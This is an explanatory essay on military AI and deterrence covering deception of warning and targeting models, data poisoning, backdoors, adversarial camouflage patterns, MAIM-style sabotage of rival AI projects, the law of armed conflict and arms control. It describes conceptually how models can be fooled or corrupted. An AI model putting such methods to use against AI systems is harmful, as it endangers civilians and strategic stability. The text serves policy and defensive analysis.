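In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. A review by Karadeniz (2025) highlights the book's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine fabricated media with false signals and radar deception. According to the review, Geist holds that the limits of reasoning under uncertainty make total battlefield awareness unreachable. One chapter considers strategic stability if deception has the upper hand, and appendices support the book's case with the mathematics of tracking and camouflage. The conclusion is one of "tempered" optimism.

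The mathematics makes this argument more precise than most in the field, but the argument still depends on assumptions about how well future sensors and decoys will work. Experience in Ukraine is a reason for caution, because retraining and human observers quickly reduced the value of any obvious disguise there. That experience may not apply as well to missile launchers, which can spend most of their time in tunnels, while truck convoys have to use the same roads every week within sight of drones.

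Horowitz expects that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to strike back, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways that allow escalation at machine speed, which is another reason to value protected forces. Deception that hides launchers would then reduce both this risk and the risk of a first strike, as long as the owner trusts the deception to work.

Stability also depends on what the rival believes. A hidden force deters a rival only if the rival suspects that it hasn't found every launcher. If deception convinces the rival that its model has found all 50, the rival could strike, fail to disarm the victim, and face nuclear retaliation. A state may therefore want its rival to know that some launchers are decoys, but not which ones.

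### How deception could invite an attack

The same vulnerability is dangerous in a system that watches for an attack. Geist and Lohn imagine an AI adviser that tells leaders whether a rival is about to strike but isn't connected to any weapon. They say the rival could mislead it by hacking the computers, corrupting the training data or manipulating what the trained system sees.

A rival could corrupt the data through its own behavior. If it sends its submarines to sea every spring for an exercise and nothing follows, the model may learn that such departures are harmless, even though one could later be preparation for an attack. Human analysts can make the same mistake, but a rival that understands how a model learns could deliberately build the misleading pattern over years.

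In Geist and Lohn's most alarming case, a rival thinks it has found a pattern of launches and flight paths that the adviser would classify as safe even with missiles in the air. The rival might then believe it could strike without retaliation, and that belief could cause a war even if it were wrong.

A rational government would need extraordinary confidence to act on such a belief. It couldn't test the pattern on the real system, other sensors and people might notice the missiles, and the target could still retaliate after they landed. The scenario is logically possible and the workshops discussed it, but no exercise or incident supports it. It is more worrying for a state with few missiles in known places, which could lose them all if its warning were briefly delayed.

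When participants in the third workshop discussed how to stop a rival from tracking launchers, those from the policy world suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI. Geist and Lohn note that most of them were unfamiliar with the technical methods for deceiving a model. Even so, their choice matches the general's preference for bombing the radar. Nuclear powers worried about a surprise attack would have to protect their satellites and cables even if no one could fool their software.

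Researchers disagree about whether better deception would be desirable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "fog of war machine" among possible superweapons because it could mask a state's true intentions or capabilities. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with Geist's. The two views are partly compatible, because deception can make a first strike less attractive by hiding a retaliatory force or more attractive by hiding preparations for an attack. A state that buys the technology to protect its retaliatory force can also use it to prepare an attack, and its rivals can't be sure which it intends.

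### Sabotaging a rival's AI before it exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about another kind of attack, the sabotage of projects to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state close to building it would frighten its rivals, who would threaten to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

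The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. It would be meant to stop a rival from gaining lasting dominance, and it would probably take place in peacetime. Battlefield countermeasures are usually used to win a fight that has already begun or seems about to begin.

The reasons for acting early differ too. In the worked example, a state strikes because it expects war soon and wants the advantage of striking first. Under MAIM, a state acts because it fears becoming hopelessly weak in a few years, even if nobody plans to attack it now. Backups for military models would reduce the incentive to seek an advantage in an expected war, but not the incentive to prevent long-term weakness.

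Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual threats of sabotage could keep the peace if states agreed on clear escalation steps, built data centres far from cities and let others see what happened inside them. But they acknowledge that fear of a rival's breakthrough may tempt leaders into preventive attacks, as when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Three RAND researchers examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

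The case for MAIM rests largely on the nuclear analogy. But while a nuclear power can be fairly sure that a retaliatory strike would devastate its enemy, a saboteur can't be nearly as sure of stopping an AI project, because the developers may have saved copies of the model and could resume training in another data centre. If the developers doubt the threat, they may go ahead, and the rival then has to choose between accepting the result and using greater force.

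Covert sabotage of a company's AI training could also affect military systems, because armed forces adapt commercial models. A government that found the sabotage in one of its own systems would have to judge whether the saboteur meant to slow the company's research or to prepare for war.

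## What does the law forbid, and what restraint is possible?

No treaty deals specifically with fooling an enemy's model, so lawyers apply older rules. Most of these are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran haven't. Many of its rules still bind those three as customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states.

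In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute in The Hague works out how these rules might apply. He points out that lawyers have written a great deal about the duties of armies that use AI but little about the duties of those that interfere with it. If it is unclear which side carried out an attack, each can blame the other, and both may neglect the precautions that protect civilians.

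### When is interference an attack?

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A sticker or an altered training file isn't violent in itself, but since cyber operations became common, many lawyers have counted an act as an attack if the person behind it intends or expects it to cause death, injury or damage. Someone who attacks a model in the technical sense may therefore not be an attacker in law, so it is clearer to call the two sides the operator and the interfering side.

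A side's duties depend on whether its act counts as an attack. Under Article 57(2), a side that carries out an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military and to keep harm to civilians low. It must also call the attack off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). A side whose act falls short of an attack must still direct its operations only against military objectives (Article 48), take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57(1)) and protect civilians under its control from the effects of the fighting (Article 58). But it doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

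Kwik's test is what the interfering side wants and what it can foresee.

| What the interfering side wants | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's weapon hits the operator's own forces | The model takes its own side's tanks for the enemy's | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | The model takes handbags at a market for rifles | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its shots, no matter on what | The model sees tanks that aren't there | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
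| The model makes more errors of any kind | Its accuracy falls in towns | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The model overlooks the interfering side's forces | A pattern on uniforms hides soldiers | Usually no |

Experts disagree most about shots that miss their targets because a defender interfered with the weapon. The Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that a group of experts published in 2020, covers hackers who interfere with a weapon without taking full control of it. If they intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately, they take on an attacker's duties. If they merely foresee that it will strike indiscriminately, they may breach the duty of care, but the operator remains the attacker. William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, similarly describes a "parry", in which a defender deflects an attack without choosing where it lands.

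Kwik goes further and would make the interfering side responsible for indiscriminate strikes it could foresee. He argues that even the most careful operator often can't see a computed pattern before it takes effect, so only the side that made it can protect the civilians. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from real targets. Boothby would probably call that a parry, but under Kwik's test Britain's responsibility depends on how clearly it could foresee where the bombs would fall.

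Kwik's rule protects civilians better when the danger is close and predictable. But taken literally, it might also classify the builder of a plywood tank as an attacker, because anyone who puts a decoy in a village can foresee that shots will land there. Article 37(2) lists decoys among lawful ruses. Kwik's reason for shifting responsibility is weaker for a plywood tank than for an invisible pattern, since a person who looks closely can see that the tank is fake.

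The test also depends on intent, which is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from the method. A backdoor gives its maker so much control over what the model does, and when, that the maker almost certainly wanted the result. A printed pattern is weaker evidence, and its owner can remove it afterwards. Often only the operator can examine the failed model, so establishing what happened may depend on whether the operator kept good records and is willing to show them.

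### A pattern that hides a truck

Article 37(2) permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an adversary without breaking another rule of the law of armed conflict. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A pattern that makes a detector miss a truck is camouflage, so it is permitted.

Suppose the drone misses the painted ammunition truck and dives at a farmer's van instead. The drone's operator is responsible despite the enemy's deception, because the operator launched the attack and had to verify the target. The paint doesn't relieve the truck's owner of its ordinary duties under Article 58, such as avoiding, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

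Responsibility could shift if the truck's crew knew from earlier trips that the pattern makes drones strike the nearest other vehicle. If the crew then drove through civilian traffic, the harm would be foreseeable, and on Kwik's reasoning the crew's side would be carrying out an attack.

Kwik acknowledges a broader reading under which any serious harm to an enemy's military capacity counts as an attack, even if it makes the enemy's weapons less violent. Hiding a truck might then be an attack. This would change little in practice, because hiding usually adds so little risk for civilians that the truck's owner could easily meet an attacker's duties.

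### A pattern that makes a truck look like a bus

The second pattern makes the model label the truck "civilian bus", although to a person it still looks like a military truck with odd paint. This raises the question of perfidy, which means inviting an adversary's confidence that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray it. Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and the Article lists pretending to be a civilian as an example.

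Fooling the drone so that the truck can drive past doesn't, by itself, kill, injure or capture anyone. Some lawyers call such deception "simple perfidy" because it abuses the law's protection but falls outside the wording of Article 37(1). If soldiers in the truck used the deception to shoot the drone's crew, that article's prohibition could apply. The Russian supply trucks that drove through Crimea disguised as civilian dump trucks also seem to fit the description of simple perfidy, at least while they only carried supplies.

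Whether Article 37's ban on perfidy applies depends on whose confidence is betrayed. Kwik thinks "adversary" in the article means a human being. On this view, a model just executes its program, so nobody can betray its trust. Kwik also sets out the opposite view, that the model is an extension of its operator's will. The operator trained it to spare buses because the law requires that, so whoever exploits that training abuses the operator's respect for the law. Kwik thinks perfidy is easier to establish if a person is involved, for example if an operator sees "civilian bus" on the screen and cancels the strike.

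The purpose of the prohibition favours the broader reading. Armies spare buses because they usually carry civilians, and each military truck that passes as a bus makes that assumption less reliable. An army that loses enough soldiers this way may retrain its model to give the "bus" label less weight, or lower its threshold for striking buses. Either change would put real passengers at greater risk, whether the disguise had fooled a person or software. But a soldier facing prosecution is entitled to a narrow reading of the words, and a model's score between 0 and 1 is not obviously "confidence". States could resolve the ambiguity by agreeing that feigning protected status to a machine counts as feigning it to the machine's user.

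Intent is a further difficulty. The maker of a pattern may want only to lower the score for "truck" and not know that the model will output "bus", since an army can rarely test its patterns on the enemy's model. Kwik distinguishes this from a pattern computed to produce a protected label. Deliberately making the model detect Red Cross staff would be more serious, because inflicting harm by abusing the emblem is a war crime. If the label appears by accident, it is much harder to show an intent to abuse the law.

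An army might also cause an enemy weapon's model to falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of the army's headquarters, so that the weapon cancels its strike as disproportionate. This resembles human shielding, which Article 51(7) prohibits. Kwik's first instinct is that it isn't shielding, because no real civilians are in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could argue otherwise.

If the operator later strikes a real bus because it no longer trusts the label, the operator is responsible for that strike, even if the disguise was also unlawful. Under Article 51(8), one side's breach doesn't release the other from its duties towards civilians.

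### Poisoned data that steers weapons towards homes

Suppose the interfering side corrupts training data so that the enemy's weapons misidentify apartment blocks as barracks. If that side wants civilians to die, Article 51(2) forbids the act, which may also be a war crime under Article 85(3). Using the enemy's weapons doesn't change this, and a failed attempt still counts as an attack.

The case is harder when the interfering side only wants the weapons to miss its troops, but they hit homes instead. The Oslo Manual would leave an attacker's duties with the operator. Under Kwik's test, they pass to the interfering side if it could reasonably foresee the harm. That is often doubtful with poisoned data, because the operator may not use the model for months or years, and alone decides where to use it. Kwik gives the example of poisoning that makes a system fire too readily. If the enemy won't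 use the system until next month, and only at its own discretion, he thinks it unreasonable to expect the interfering side to calculate the civilian harm. The operation may still breach the duty of constant care. Harm from a backdoor is easier to foresee, because its maker chooses when and where to activate it by showing the system the trigger.

This gives armies an incentive not to study how the enemy will use a poisoned model, since an army that knows little has a better legal defence than one that studied the question carefully. Courts could limit this incentive by judging commanders on what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, as the word "reasonably" in Kwik's test implies, rather than on what they found out.

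The operator may also be at fault. Article 36 requires states to review new weapons before adopting them, and Kwik thinks a breach is easier to show if the developers trained the model on data of unknown origin. If they took every reasonable precaution and a skilled enemy still planted a backdoor, they have a good defence, but it no longer holds once there is new evidence of a problem. For example, a commander who sees a weapon turn towards housing twice in one morning must stop using it, regardless of who corrupted the data.

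Both sides can therefore be responsible for the same deaths, the interfering side for causing the error and the operator for failing to catch it. No court appears to have decided such a case. Kwik presents the framework as a guide for soldiers who want to obey the law.

### What RAND recommends

Most of these rules apply only once an armed conflict has begun. They do little about a backdoor planted in peacetime, or about tampering with a warning system during a crisis that hasn't yet become a war. To reduce those dangers, states have to restrain themselves or agree on limits.

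RAND's 2026 study for the British Foreign Office urges governments to treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. It has six recommendations. Governments should:

- bring attacks on AI into international talks about military AI;
- share information with allies about threats, incidents, new techniques and the difficulty of identifying attackers;
- review every significant incident afterwards to find its cause and strategic effects;
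- train diplomats and defence officials, so that knowledge isn't confined to technical teams;
- make military AI, nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure more robust, with recovery plans and fallbacks;
- agree on red lines, possible responses and communication channels with rivals.

A state can start on fallbacks, training and reviews without anyone's consent, and they are useful even if every rival ignores them. Good fallbacks, for example, give a rival less reason to strike first. But reviews must be quick to help in a crisis, and the inquiry into the Minab strike took most of a year.

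Red lines and communication channels work only if a rival cooperates, or at least pays attention. A government might announce that it would treat tampering with its missile-warning models as preparation for a nuclear attack. The rival would know what to avoid if it could tell which models those were. A vaguer red line, such as one protecting "critical AI", would be easier to announce but would invite the rival to test where it lay. A channel helps only if both sides have something credible to say. RAND recommends sharing incident reports with allies, but a rival is the one who might mistake a fault for an attack. Britain and Russia, for example, could agree in advance to exchange a few facts after a failure, such as when it began and which kinds of system it affected, without handing over any software.

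RAND's published summary gives no evidence that these measures would prevent a crisis. The case for them is that most cost little compared with the weapons they concern, and that similar arrangements, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, lasted through many changes in relations between the two countries.

### What existing agreements cover

Governments have issued several statements on military AI since 2023. They mostly concern how a state should use its own AI, and none of the main ones includes a rule against interfering with someone else's.

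The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries endorsed it. It calls for rigorous testing of safety and security, trained personnel, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text left that out. The declaration isn't legally binding. It encourages governments to protect their own models but has no provision on attacking foreign ones.

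The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the same year. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its 20 principles on 5 February 2026, and the United States and China did not. The principles include human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them.

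American support has also declined at the United Nations. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee approved the first resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States voted for it, but a year later voted against a successor text, objecting that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The Assembly still adopted the text by 167 votes to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

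That resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States didn't attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple information exchanges. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that they reached no consensus and that Russia opposed any binding measure. In early November the UN adopted the resolution for a third year, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Judging by the date, this was the committee vote, which the full Assembly normally confirms in December.

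Separate talks on lethal autonomous weapons have also stalled. On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules instead, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker outcome.

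#### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most important position the United States and China share on the subject, because both have nuclear weapons and advanced AI. It is a political statement that does not define control or provide a way to verify compliance.

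In December 2025, the General Assembly tried to make human control of nuclear weapons a global demand. Its resolution covers the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, not only the decision to launch. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, four of the countries with the most to restrain, voted against it, and China did not. Opposing the resolution doesn't necessarily mean supporting machine control, since the American, British and French governments had jointly committed to human control in 2022.

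Human control also doesn't address the danger that matters most for algorithmic countermeasures, which is that a president who personally makes every decision may still rely on a warning that an enemy has corrupted. Klare notes that many experts fear this "poisoning" of nuclear decision-making with false data. Keeping a person in charge lets someone doubt a false warning, as Petrov did in 1983, but it doesn't forbid a rival from causing one.

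UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists intentional attacks on AI systems in *AI and International Security* (2023) as a category of risk that confidence-building measures could address. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) proposed taking up AI under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. That route looks unpromising for now, since the treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

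### Why limits on tools are hard to verify

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how nuclear inspectors enforced a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no equivalent for AI, because the methods for examining the inside of a network don't yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

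A ban on algorithmic countermeasures would be hard to verify. A countermeasure can be a file that fits on a memory card, which its owner can copy, hide or delete before an inspector arrives, and making it leaves no trace like that of a uranium plant. It can also be a pattern painted on a truck. An inspector can't tell from the truck alone whether the pattern is ordinary camouflage or was computed to fool a particular detector. To find out, the inspector would need the detector, and no army would lend its own.

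A ban on developing attacks would also stop most work on defence, because adversarial training and red teams both depend on attacks. An inspector who found attack tools like those of DARPA's SABER programme in a Chinese laboratory couldn't tell whether they were meant for defence or attack, and they might well be meant for both.

States could instead try to reassure each other by proving that their models are robust, but the proof would help a rival attack them. A rival with the weights could compute attacks directly, and one allowed only to query the model could train an imitation of it and develop attacks on that. A rival could also use a list of the attacks that a model withstood to choose which ones to try next. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a model reached a certain score on a certain test without revealing its weights. The rival would still have to believe that the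 same model was running on the weapon and that the test included the attacks that matter.

Any such proof would soon be out of date. Saltini warns that fixing one vulnerability can make others worse, so a certificate for last month's model is weak evidence about this month's. Armies that retrain their models every few weeks would need inspectors almost permanently.

A simple inequality shows what poor verification does to an agreement. Suppose a state gains $G$ by cheating, is caught with probability $d$, and loses $C$ if caught. It has reason to comply only if

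$$dC > G, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{C}{G} > \frac{1}{d}$$

If inspectors would catch a secret paint pattern 2% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain to deter its use. A diplomatic protest over some camouflaged trucks would be far too weak.

### Limiting targets instead of tools

States could agree not to use these tools against certain systems, without restricting the tools themselves. Each would promise not to tamper with the models, sensors and data that another relies on to detect a missile launch or control its nuclear weapons. Inspectors wouldn't need to search laboratories or assess paint patterns, and states could continue research on attack and defence. The owner of a protected system would watch for breaches, which it already has strong reason to do.

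The inequality is also more favourable here. A government that found a rival inside its missile-warning system might think a nuclear attack was coming, so the intruder's possible loss $C$ includes nuclear war. Even a small chance of discovery could then outweigh the gain. A state also benefits when its rival can see that no missiles are in the air, so it has a reason to comply that it doesn't have with battlefield drones.

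The missile defence treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 offers a precedent. Each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other national means the other used to check compliance, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The promise restricted what they could do to those systems but left them free to own jammers and camouflage nets. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, contained a similar promise and expired in February 2026.

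Some inspection would still be needed, because the owner of a warning model may never find a well-made backdoor, and an intruder caught inside the system could claim to have been spying rather than preparing sabotage. States could reduce this ambiguity by banning any intrusion into these systems, but intelligence agencies would resist because they want to know how a rival's warning system works.

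The parties would also have to specify which systems the promise covers. If a state listed every satellite and link that its nuclear and conventional forces share, the agreement could protect much of its conventional war effort, and the rival would probably refuse. If it listed only systems used solely by its nuclear forces, the shared ones would be unprotected. A narrow list would also leave some of the danger in place because, as SIPRI points out, AI in conventional forces can drive nuclear escalation too.

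Governments could begin with the few systems that serve only nuclear warning or command, and add others as they separate them from conventional networks. The United States, Russia and China could each make the promise publicly without waiting for a treaty. Unilateral promises are more likely than a treaty because Washington and Moscow are reluctant to accept binding rules on military AI. They are also easier to withdraw, but they would give a rival a definite statement to cite if it found someone tampering with its warning system.
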